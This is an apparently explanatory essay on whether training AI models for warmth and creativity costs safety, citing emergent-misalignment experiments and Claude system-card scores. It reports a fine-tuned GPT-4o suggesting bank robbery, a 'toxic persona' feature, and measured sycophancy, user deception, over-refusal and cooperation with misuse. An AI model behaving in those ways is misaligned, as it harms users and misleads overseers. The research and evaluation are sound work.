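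Training on examples about only one subject can also change a model's whole character. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked the retrained model for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank. The researchers found an internal feature that they associate with a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. In a related experiment, a model trained on insecure code returned to normal after further training on about 200 harmless examples.

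A developer who trains for warmth might therefore get other traits of a warm character, including deference. But the same tendency could be useful if the training examples show someone who is both kind and hard to manipulate. For now, training seems a better way to produce such a character than steering. A model judge rated the character-trained models by Maiya and colleagues more coherent than steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons.

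### How the scores moved between Claude models

The most direct evidence on whether commercial models can combine character with safety comes from system cards, the reports on ability and safety that developers publish with new models. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. Anthropic's cards are more useful here because they score warmth and creativity in the same test as sycophancy, deception and refusal.

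Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes a test in which other Claude models play users and developers in about 1,600 scenarios, each run twice. A Claude judge scores every conversation on several dozen qualities. The card defines warmth as a positive attitude toward the user, including during disagreement, so agreeing with everything should not earn a high score.

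The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with two other Anthropic models: Sonnet 5, from a less capable line, and Mythos 5, from a more capable one. "Better" means a more desirable result, such as less over-refusal.

| Quality | Opus 5 against Opus 4.8 | Against Sonnet 5 | Against Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | No better | Better | Better |
| Creative work | Better | Better | Better |
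| Discouraging or moralising tone | Level | Level | Worse |
| Condescension | Slightly worse | Slightly worse | Slightly worse |
| Sycophancy | Level or better | Level or better | Level or better |
| Deceiving users | Level or better | Level or better | Level or better |
| Over-refusal | Better | Better | Slightly worse |
| Cooperating with misuse | Better | Better | Better |

Opus 5 cooperated less with misuse than any of the other models and did the best creative work. It was also warmer than two of them. This combination would be unlikely if there were a strong tradeoff between safety and warmth or creativity.

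People who tried Opus 5 before its release noticed a condescending tone, especially in early versions. More refusals can't explain this, since Opus 5 over-refused less than Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was better at disclosing its own bad or lazy work but could be overdramatic about it, and testers complained of theatrical retractions. This greater honesty seems to have made the model melodramatic rather than cold.

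Other releases that year show different patterns. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports more warmth, humour and creative quality than in earlier models, while deceptive behaviour fell by more than half compared with Opus 4.6 and over-refusal did not increase. Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found its tone slightly more discouraging or moralising, which may have been a side effect of reducing sycophancy.

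These are a company's measurements of its own products, and the judge belongs to the same family as the models it scores, so it might have the same biases about what sounds warm. The judge also scores every conversation on every quality. The average for warmth therefore includes coding sessions and attempts at fraud, which makes it a poor measure of how Claude talks to someone who is grieving.

*Claude's values across models and languages*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, used Claude to label the values expressed in 309,815 real conversations and reduced them to four scales. One runs from warmth to rigour and another from deference to caution. Sonnet 4.6 was the warmest of the three models, at 0.17 standard deviations toward warmth, while Opus 4.6 was 0.10 toward rigour. If the scores follow a bell curve with a similar spread for each model, a random conversation with Sonnet 4.6 would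 be warmer than a random one with Opus 4.6 only about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Opus 4.7 was by far the most cautious of the three and more likely to criticise users' work. Anthropic also describes it as the most rigorous, but the published averages imply that it was about as warm as Opus 4.6. So caution increased a lot without a similar loss of warmth. However, the first scale can't show whether a model became both warmer and more rigorous, because it treats the two as opposites, so equal gains would cancel out.

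The same models were also warmer in Hindi and Arabic than in English and Russian, after Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. They were most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic doesn't know why, but suggests that the amount and kind of training data in each language may be part of the reason. How warm Claude seems to a user therefore depends on more than its safety training.

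Rising ability is the main difficulty in reading the trends between releases. Suppose that warmth *W* increases with general ability *C* but falls by *k* points for every point of safety *S*. The change from one model to the next is then

$$\Delta W = \Delta C - k\,\Delta S$$

Suppose *k* is 0.5, so each added point of safety lowers warmth by half a point. If greater ability adds 3 points of warmth and safety rises by 2 points, the extra safety takes away 1 point of warmth, and warmth still rises by 2. A reader of the system card would see both scores improve. The trends therefore show that developers can make models safer and warmer at the same time, but they don't rule out that the added safety reduced warmth.

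Comparing versions of one model saved during its training would be a better guide than comparing two releases, because the saved versions differ less in ability. Anthropic made the final version of Opus 5 less condescending than earlier ones. If sycophancy and cooperation with misuse did not rise between those versions, the improvement in tone did not make the model less safe.
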